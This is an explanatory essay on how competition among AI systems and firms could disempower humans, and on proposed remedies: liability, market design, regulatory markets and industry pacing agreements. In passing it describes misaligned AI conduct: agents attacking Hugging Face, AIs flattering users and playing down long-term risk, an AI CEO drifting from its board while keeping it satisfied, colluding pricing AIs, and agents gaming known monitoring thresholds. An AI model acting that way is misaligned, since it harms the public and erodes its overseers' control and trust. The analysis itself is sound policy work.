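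Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In a much faster version, automated organisations that bargain over the internet win people over with free houses, and early in the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories. Every version ends the same way because each includes the pressure to produce more, faster, and some company always gains by automating whichever job people still do slowly.

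The variants make the claim clearer, but they are weak evidence for it because Critch chose how each would end. They are more useful for showing why a narrow remedy could fail. A law that protected managers' jobs, for example, would not stop companies from automating everything else. Critch recommends both giving AIs strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure on them.

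### Where would an aligned firm go wrong?

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that the AIs in the story were simply misaligned with their owners. Christiano developed the objection, arguing that an AI that serves its shareholders can automate, cut costs and reinvest as well as any other, and that competition does not determine what the shareholders eventually do with the proceeds. Critch therefore needed to show where an aligned firm acts against its owners, and Christiano could not find such a point in the story. If food or oxygen ran short, Christiano argued, AIs working for people would try as hard to secure them as other AIs tried to build factories.

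Paying for people's needs would slow a firm's growth, but perhaps not by much. Christiano imagined an economy in which savers invest 99% of their income on average and one person invests only 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. The loss is even smaller if wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving. The person's wealth then grows by a factor of

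10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

so their share falls by about 31%. Christiano noted that taxes usually move more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

Aligned AIs could also warn people. An AI chief executive that foresaw trouble would tell its board, and if other companies' boards got the same warning from their own AIs, the companies could negotiate a joint slowdown. Kosoy added that people could leave the design of cooperative AI to aligned AIs. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that the United States, its allies and China produced more than 40% of the world's output and had a larger share of its computing. Their governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If truthful AIs told leaders that they and everyone else were about to die, the leaders would have the motive and the power to act.

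This is a strong reply to the extinction story because it does not rely on altruism. It assumes only that owners and rulers want to live and that their AIs tell them the truth early enough for them to act.

### Critch's answers

Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. He describes a board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to keep it aligned with the board's wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match those wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. All the boards would prefer that every company kept holding such meetings, but a company that did so alone would lose out to its competitors, just as a haulage AI would if it alone asked its owner about a contract. Competition law might stop the boards from agreeing to keep the meetings.

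He also argued that small departures from perfect alignment compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This is alarming only if errors multiply and nobody corrects them, but an AI that is trying to help would look for its own mistakes.

Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its board happy with each decision, while drifting further from what the board really wants, is a standard example of misalignment. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "misaligned" means. One reader of the exchange suggested judging how misaligned an AI is partly by how much work the meetings take. By this measure, an AI that a small team can correct in a couple of days was only slightly misaligned, while one that takes a large part of its original training effort to correct was badly misaligned from the start.

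In another of Critch's examples, two countries both want to preserve human values, but a business culture that cares only about growth takes over in one, and the other copies it to keep up. Christiano asked why this culture would outgrow people who care about human welfare and invest just as heavily. Critch suggested that the growth-minded parts of both countries would cooperate easily because their aim is so simple. Christiano answered that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose business, so selection would work against such manufacturers. Critch then proposed that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That would benefit both, but two aligned firms could make the same deal, so it does not explain why indifference to people would be an advantage.

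Critch put at least a 10% chance on such a race between cultures causing human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance on a takeover by a single AI. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment between each AI and its principal would remove most of the risk. Neither derived these judgements from a model.

### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a fuller account of how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. It argues that states and economies serve people as well as they do because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people. Workers' pay has accounted for about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of it, so firms need people both as staff and as customers. Governments need them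 as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AIs take over most of this work, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, and voters and consumers lose much of their leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on revenue from oil or similar sources. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found no such effect in 2011. The danger with AI may be greater than in oil states, which still need human soldiers and police who can refuse to fire on a crowd. But rulers who depend on people's labour may still treat them badly, as slave owners did.

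Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. But AIs could keep spreading such an ideology after its human followers were gone, so it could do far more damage.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, markets and culture can make one another worse, even though we might hope they would keep one another in check. For example, if people lose their wages and the state supports them by taxing AI firms, they will depend on a state that no longer depends on their income. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, co-author David Duvenaud predicted that many citizens would become full-time activists, because they could only raise their income by persuading the government to pay their group more.

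Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. If it is relative, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy does. If it is absolute, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### When does a smaller share mean less control?

Suppose people's spending makes up 90% of an economy and grows 2% a year, while trade among AI-run firms makes up the other 10% and grows 30% a year.

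| Year | Human spending | Trade among AI-run firms | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 99 | 37 | 73% |
| 10 | 110 | 138 | 44% |
| 20 | 134 | 1,901 | 7% |

After twenty years, people spend 49% more than at the start, but their share has fallen to 7%. We cannot tell from the table alone whether they have lost control.

Whether a household ends up better off depends partly on prices. Say a household starts with 100, spends 30 of it on housing, energy and food, and has 149 after twenty years. If AI firms have bid up the price of these necessities fivefold, they now cost 150, and the household cannot afford them. If prices have stayed the same, it lives better than before.

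It also matters who can direct the AI firms. Firms already sell much of their output to one another on people's behalf, as when a mill buys wheat to make flour for people's bread. If people own the AI firms, their low share of spending may only mean that they are saving. If the owners diverted a tenth of the AI firms' trade to goods for people in year 20, that would add 190, more than all human spending that year. If the firms made this change when the owners asked, the owners would still be in control.

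People could lose their political influence even if both prices and ownership were favourable to them. Suppose the government taxes all spending and trade at the same rate. At the start, people provide 90% of its revenue, so it would go bankrupt if they refused to pay. In year 20, their refusal would cost it 7% of its revenue.

### Who owns the AI firms?

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would keep control of the economy through ownership. If AIs do all the work and receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Owners could have AIs invest for them, and competition would not force owners to let the AIs own anything. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. AIs might also have nothing to save if their pay fell as low as in Hanson's economy of copied minds.

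Jan Kulveit replied that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them. Davidson answered that this is already true. But people who lose their savings today can still work, whereas people who live entirely on capital income would have nothing to fall back on. Investing in the right firms may also be difficult. In the same debate, a defender of the paper noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. Such restrictions would not necessarily help AIs, since they would apply to AIs too, but they would concentrate wealth among the people who could invest.

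Owners may also have little say over what they own. Kulveit's example was the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the King's name, although the King no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter pointed out that Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and that later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to him. This history therefore resembles a violent takeover at least as much as a gradual drift.

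An owner could also hand over power willingly. One of the paper's authors imagined people who agree to be rich for a hundred years and then let their AI do as it likes. Davidson answered that they could leave their wealth to an AI that represents their interests. But someone who cares only about the next hundred years has little reason to insist on such an AI, and an intent-aligned AI would carry out the original deal.

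Davidson thinks every human could lose power even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Most people could still lose out if power were concentrated. If one person in a thousand owned all the AI firms in the table, humans would control the whole economy in year 20, but the other 999 would share at most the 7%.

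### Can aligned advisers fix the problem in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known objection in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects powerful people to ask AIs how a new way of running a company or country would affect their own position, and to reject it if the answer is that they would lose control. They can do this out of self-interest, without coordinating with anyone. He also argues that keeping everyone alive would cost little, because food for all of humanity costs about 1% of the world's output, a share that would fall as the economy grew. Another participant replied that living as comfortably as today takes far more than food.

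David Krueger, another co-author, replied that waiting for human decisions would be fatal for an organisation whose rivals could simulate a whole meeting in seconds. Greenblatt answered that people could let AIs make the decisions and still decide how to spend the profits. He thought the disagreement was partly about whether safety slows a company's growth once or permanently. If two companies of equal size grow 30% a year and one pauses for three months to make its AI safe, it will always be about 94% as large as its rival. If safety instead reduces its growth to 27% a year permanently, it will be less than a third as large after fifty years.

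Some problems require coordination, even when everyone has good advice. In comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to make threats they cannot withdraw, or the weaker ones might reject a complicated treaty for fear that it would slowly disempower them. The author was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together. Duvenaud accepts that agents aligned to one person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem of gradual disempowerment on their principals' behalf.

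People also have to want the advice. The researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI that only satisfies people's preferences will not make them wiser. If half of all decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to end a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. Davidson relies on something similar when he tries to strengthen the paper's case. He imagines a society that comes to prefer mildly misaligned AIs, which do not seek power but flatter their users and play down long-term risks. He doubts that the misalignment would last, because people would have millions of fast AIs working on alignment for years.

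Because the process is gradual, Davidson would leave most of the work on it until it has begun and people understand it better. The table suggests this could be risky. In year 5, the human share is still 73%, slightly above the share of consumer spending in American output today. If a government waited until then for clear evidence and spent the next five years negotiating, the human share would have fallen to 44% before it acted.

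*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In the history of technology, people have organised, resisted and changed course, often because of what they expected to happen. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause an upheaval before the AI itself arrives, which Jedlička calls a social singularity. This is a good reason to doubt that society would slide smoothly into helplessness, but the outcome could still be bad because resistance can fail or turn violent. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that resistance would become harder as surveillance improves and companies use their wealth to shape public opinion.

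### Aligned with whom?

Christiano challenged others to show where an aligned firm acts against its shareholders. This leaves out everyone who owns no shares, such as the road users whom the haulage companies endanger. If "aligned" means intent-aligned, every AI can be aligned and the outcome still be bad for other people, as the pricing experiments have shown on a small scale. Nobody has shown that such harms would grow until all humans lost control. Greenblatt accepts that very fast industrial growth could do extreme environmental damage, up to boiling the oceans, but expects some humans to survive and stay in charge.

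Shareholders can suffer too if an AI serves the share price rather than their interests. A commenter on Critch's post mentioned a company that raises its value by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, and another that does so by ruining a competitor in which the same person has invested. An AI that served its owners' overall welfare would avoid both. But a million shareholders who live in different places and own different things don't share one set of wishes for an AI to follow, so the one-principal assumption fails here.

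Kulveit's main reply to Greenblatt and Davidson was that most AIs will work for institutions, whose interests differ from those of the people who nominally run them. If a government's AIs are loyal to the state as a whole, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If the AIs are loyal to the president, the country moves towards personal dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not notice the first problem and change the AIs' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue its declared purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit doubts that leaders have this much freedom. He thinks chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions more than they direct them.

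## Can competition make AI systems safer?

Even if leaders cannot resist competition, it may give people some protection by offering them a choice of AI systems. Someone who can compare several systems may do well even if none is aligned with their wishes, provided each is wrong in a different way.

### Errors that cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, turn this idea into a theorem. A user has to choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts. Several companies' AIs know more, and each company wants to steer the user towards its own goals. The theorem assumes "market alignment", which means that some weighted mix of the companies' goals comes close to the user's. There must be weights w, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

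|Σ wᵢUᵢ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every possible action and state of the world. Here Uᵢ is the value of the result to company i, u is its value to the user, and ε is the largest error allowed.

Suppose a shop asks AIs which haulier to hire. It cares equally about price and punctuality, so its goal is (1, 1). One company's AI gives too much weight to price, with a goal of (1.5, 0.5), and another's gives too much to punctuality, with a goal of (0.5, 1.5). Neither AI's goal matches the shop's, but the average of the two does.

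Now suppose both companies also want the shop to spend a long time chatting, which is worth nothing to the shop. With a third number for engagement, the companies' goals are (1.5, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.5, 1.5, 0.4), while the shop's is (1, 1, 0). Every weighted average of the companies' goals has 0.4 for engagement, even with a hundred more companies that share the bias. Adding a company with the opposite bias would change the average. For example, a company that charges a flat fee loses money on long chats, so its goal might be (1, 1, −0.8), and an equal mix of the three goals is then (1, 1, 0).

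### Why a company would give honest advice

A mix of goals helps only if it changes what the AIs say. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AIs that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose half the patients need drug A and half need drug B, and the right drug is worth 1 to a patient and the wrong one 0. Each company cares about patients, but it also gains 0.6 when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 0.6 when the doctor prescribes its rival's. Without competition, company A's AI would recommend A to everybody, because even when a patient needs B, the company gets 0.6 if the doctor prescribes A and only 0.4 (1 minus 0.6) if the doctor prescribes B.

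But the doctor can test both AIs and use the better one. Suppose the doctor picks company A's AI, which recommends A to everyone who needs it and to a fifth of those who need B. Patients then get 0.9 on average, company A gets 1.02 and company B gets 0.78. If company B offered completely honest advice, the doctor would switch to its AI, and both companies would get 1. The two companies' payoffs always add up to twice the patients' benefit. So whenever patients get less than 1, at least one company does too and would gain by offering honest advice, which makes honest advice the only equilibrium.

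The general proof works the same way. If the user tests all the AIs and then relies on the best one, she gets at least V − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium, where V is what a perfectly aligned AI would have given her. The same guarantee holds if she consults all the AIs before each decision, as long as an aligned AI could have led her to the best action. Collina and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for a user who reports her beliefs honestly and is more likely, but not certain, to choose options that look better. She loses a little more because her choices are inconsistent. This guarantee also requires her information and the AIs' to overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

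This kind of competition does not remove an interest that the companies share, just as it did not remove the interest in engagement. Suppose the drug companies each own half of a firm that sells a useless vitamin, and each prescription costs the patient 0.1 and earns each company 0.2. If both AIs recommend the vitamin, each company gets 1.1, but a company that switched to honest advice would get 1, so neither switches. However, the model leaves out the profit from winning customers. If the doctor's contract were worth more than 0.1 and the doctor could tell that the vitamin was useless, either company might stop recommending it to win the contract.

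### Do real goals average out?

One reason to expect market alignment is that every developer might aim at the user's goal and miss at random. If the errors are independent and average zero, market alignment holds with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of AIs exceeds

ln(2nm/δ) / (2ε²),

where n is the number of actions and m the number of states of the world. With ten of each, an allowed error of 0.1 and δ = 5%, this comes to 415 AIs, far more than the few base models that most agents are likely to share. The formula gives a number that is sufficient, so fewer may do. But a bias towards engagement does not average zero, and no number of AIs would remove it. The main theorems don't require independent errors, only market alignment itself, but shared errors take away this reason for expecting it.

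Collina and colleagues tested the assumption on two datasets. They took 1,000 cases from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, and had GPT-4.1 mini play the user by scoring how right or wrong each action was. The same model then scored the cases again with 100 rewordings of the user's instructions, to imitate 100 developers who each missed the target slightly. The best weighted mix had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI. On MovieLens, where the target was the average rating people gave each film, the reduction was about 71%.

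On MovieLens, a plain average of the AIs did worse than the best single one. That would be very unlikely if their errors had been independent and centred on zero, so the AIs probably shared some of their mistakes. The weighted mix avoided this problem by giving most of the AIs little or no weight, but finding the weights required real ratings. On ETHICS, the same model played both the user and the AIs, so their values were bound to be fairly close. The results were similar when the AIs started from six different outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian and a legal analyst. On American opinion polls, mixes of nine models matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did.

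All these tests measured average error, while the theorem limits the largest error that could matter. A mix that agrees with the user on 999 of 1,000 scenarios and is disastrously wrong on the other would do well in the tests. The theorem also assumes that companies reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute, and that the user draws correct conclusions from what she hears.

More importantly, the theorem assumes only one user, or many users with identical wishes. Collina and colleagues therefore drop the one-decider assumption but keep the one-principal assumption. If the user is a haulage owner who wants lower costs, competition among AIs will help the owner find the longest legal gap between truck services, and the theorem guarantees no protection for other road users.

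### Second chances, rivals and lawsuits

Markets can also correct mistakes because companies can learn from each other's failed products, whereas people may never get to try again if a decisive AI has a bad goal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged every leading AI company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had been its own failure. The attack did little economic damage, but he warned that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe.

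That warning matters because a market also gives disaster more chances. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of releasing an AI that does irreversible harm, ten such developers have a chance of

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

that at least one of them will. Having many developers is an advantage only when the first failure is small enough to survive.

Competing companies have a reason to point out each other's faults and sometimes to copy each other's good practices. Amodei calls this copying a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's impression of his own company's influence, and he accepts that commercial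 pressure also drives a race to the bottom. The effect is most plausible for practices that recruits and customers can see and care about. A company's reputation with its customers does little for people who never deal with it. In El and Zou's experiments, the audience liked the social media posts that contained more disinformation.

Courts can give outsiders some of the influence that customers have. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that product liability, rather than a system of official approval, should discipline AI companies. In the example of the hundred haulage companies, one that lengthens its service gaps gains 2.9 a week and costs the others 9.9. If it had to pay them the 9.9, it would lose 7 by making the change, so it would keep to the old schedule. But if victims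 could prove only a quarter of the damage, it would pay about 2.5 and still gain from the change.

Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. They cover software, and injured people can claim even if they did not buy the product and cannot prove that its maker was careless. The rules do not cover purely financial losses, so they would not help customers who pay more because two pricing AIs have stopped competing.

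Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth 100 sells an AI with a 1% chance of doing 100,000 of damage. The expected damage is 1,000, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is 1. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to carry insurance, with premiums that rise with risk. An insurer able to pay the full claim would charge this company at least 1,000, and the AI would probably never reach the market. Agents would also deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work and forfeit it if an independent overseer found them malicious or negligent.

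### Designing the market

If ordinary competition does not protect outsiders, designers could try to build that protection into the rules of trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, asks how separate a market for AI agents should be from the human economy. It expects that, by default, the market will be unplanned and its effects will spill over freely into ordinary life. One alternative it describes is to give each person's agent the same budget in a special currency, so that rich people's agents cannot simply outbid everyone else's. The currency's issuer could enforce this, but the budgets would stay equal only if nobody could buy more of the currency with dollars.

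The later proposal by Tomašev and colleagues has four layers, because they expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes.

| Layer | Examples | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Charges for harm, automatic trading halts, identities tied to legal owners | The market's operator, mostly through software |
| Agent safety | Resistance to manipulation, a working off switch | Whoever certifies agents for entry |
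| Monitoring | Tracking of risks across the market, searches for groups that are gaining new abilities | Independent overseers with power to intervene |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, common international standards | Governments, courts and insurers |

The charges for harm would work like pollution taxes. In one example, agents share a database, and an agent that fills it with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. The operator would charge that agent a fee that rose with the amount of repetition. Victims wouldn't have to trace the damage to its source, as they would in a lawsuit, but somebody would have to estimate the damage in advance. Overseers would also keep some alarm thresholds secret, because agents that knew trading would halt at 1,000 deals a minute could stop at 999.

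A trader that disliked these rules might go elsewhere. Suppose fraud protection is worth 4 per deal to a trader and costs it 1, and the market charges it another 2 for harm to outsiders. The trader is then better off by 1 than if it dealt with strangers on the open internet. But a competing market that kept the fraud checks and dropped the charge would leave it better off by 3. Competition between markets therefore favours rules that protect traders and discourages rules that protect anyone else.

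Tomašev and colleagues answer that international agreements should leave no safe havens for misaligned agents. A single country could do something similar by refusing to enforce contracts made in markets with looser rules, or by forbidding its banks from processing payments for them. Both remedies need a central authority, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture it.

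Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for commercial drones. Licensed private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way to achieve it, and every drone company would have to hire one. The government would check only the results, so it would not need to understand every technical detail itself.

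The companies could not easily escape the law by moving abroad, because it would apply to anyone who flew drones in the country. But lenient regulators would win business, just as lenient auditors do. If being lenient brought in an extra 10 a year in fees and the licence was worth 100, it would be profitable unless the government had more than a 10% chance each year of noticing and withdrawing the licence. The government could use accident rates to check drone regulators. Checking is much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a careless regulator's record would look perfect until the first one.

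### Why developers ask for rules

The leading developers have asked for limits on themselves. Amodei's September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access. It also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

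On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and he suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He opposes a general pause. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

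*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also adopted its own waiting period, of only 14 days, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. We would expect a gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days if waiting hurts a company when its competitors don't wait, although a company might also start with a short wait for practical reasons.

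A race between two companies shows why they might want a law. Each company can either rush or wait before using its newest model to build the next one. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the company choosing the row.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Rush | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever its rival does, a company gets 2 more by rushing, so both rush and get 3. Promising to wait changes nothing if there is no penalty for breaking the promise. If a law imposes an expected fine of 3 for rushing, a company that rushes gets 5 when its rival waits and 0 when its rival rushes, while a company that waits still gets 6 and 1. Both companies then wait and get 6, and neither pays the fine.

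The expected fine has to be more than 2, so with a fine of 10, inspectors would need more than a 20% chance of catching a company that rushed. Embedded evaluators would raise that chance, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

Two companies might both wait without a law requiring it if they expected to race many times. A company that rushed would gain 2 now but lose 3 in every later round once its rival stopped waiting too. Waiting is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 0.4. Sellers keep prices high by the same logic. But if winning one round could settle the whole race, there might be no later rounds in which to punish the winner for rushing.

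### When is slowing down a cartel?

Competition law can treat an agreement on safety much like an agreement on prices. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, six days after the four laboratories spoke out. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the suit alleges the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The suit cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

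The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects such requests, even when the resulting rule would reduce competition. To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement between the companies, and similar statements on the same day may not be enough.

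If there was an agreement, safety might be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support, and that the government should mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them.

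One way to do this would be a formal exemption from antitrust law. More modestly, regulators could issue guidance that companies may share details of a dangerous fault but may not agree on launch dates. Such guidance would not make the two companies in the table wait, because each could still gain by rushing.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself. Leading companies can gain from rules that hold back newcomers. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million in revenue spends 50%. A rule that applies only to the most advanced models would spare the smaller company until it started catching up, which is when the leaders would most want it to slow down.

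Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei first proposed slowing down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would avoid "sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

The companies would ask for regulation if they were trapped in a race, since a binding rule doubles both their payoffs in the table, but they would also ask for it if they wanted protection from newcomers. Their support therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. The terms of the law are better evidence, such as whether a new company can afford to comply and whether someone other than the leading companies decides when a model is safe.

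Whether Congress will pass such a law is uncertain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation had largely stalled but could move when Democrats take control in January 2027, even if the White House resists. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic".

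An American law would also not bind companies in other countries. If a foreign company gains ground while the two in the table wait, and this lowers the payoff for each by 2, they get 4 each, which is still better than the 3 they get by racing. If it lowers their payoffs by 4, they get 2 each and would rather have no law. Amodei says he rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is also why his plan ends with an agreement with China. The American and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither could learn from a report of an accident whether the other's laboratories were waiting.
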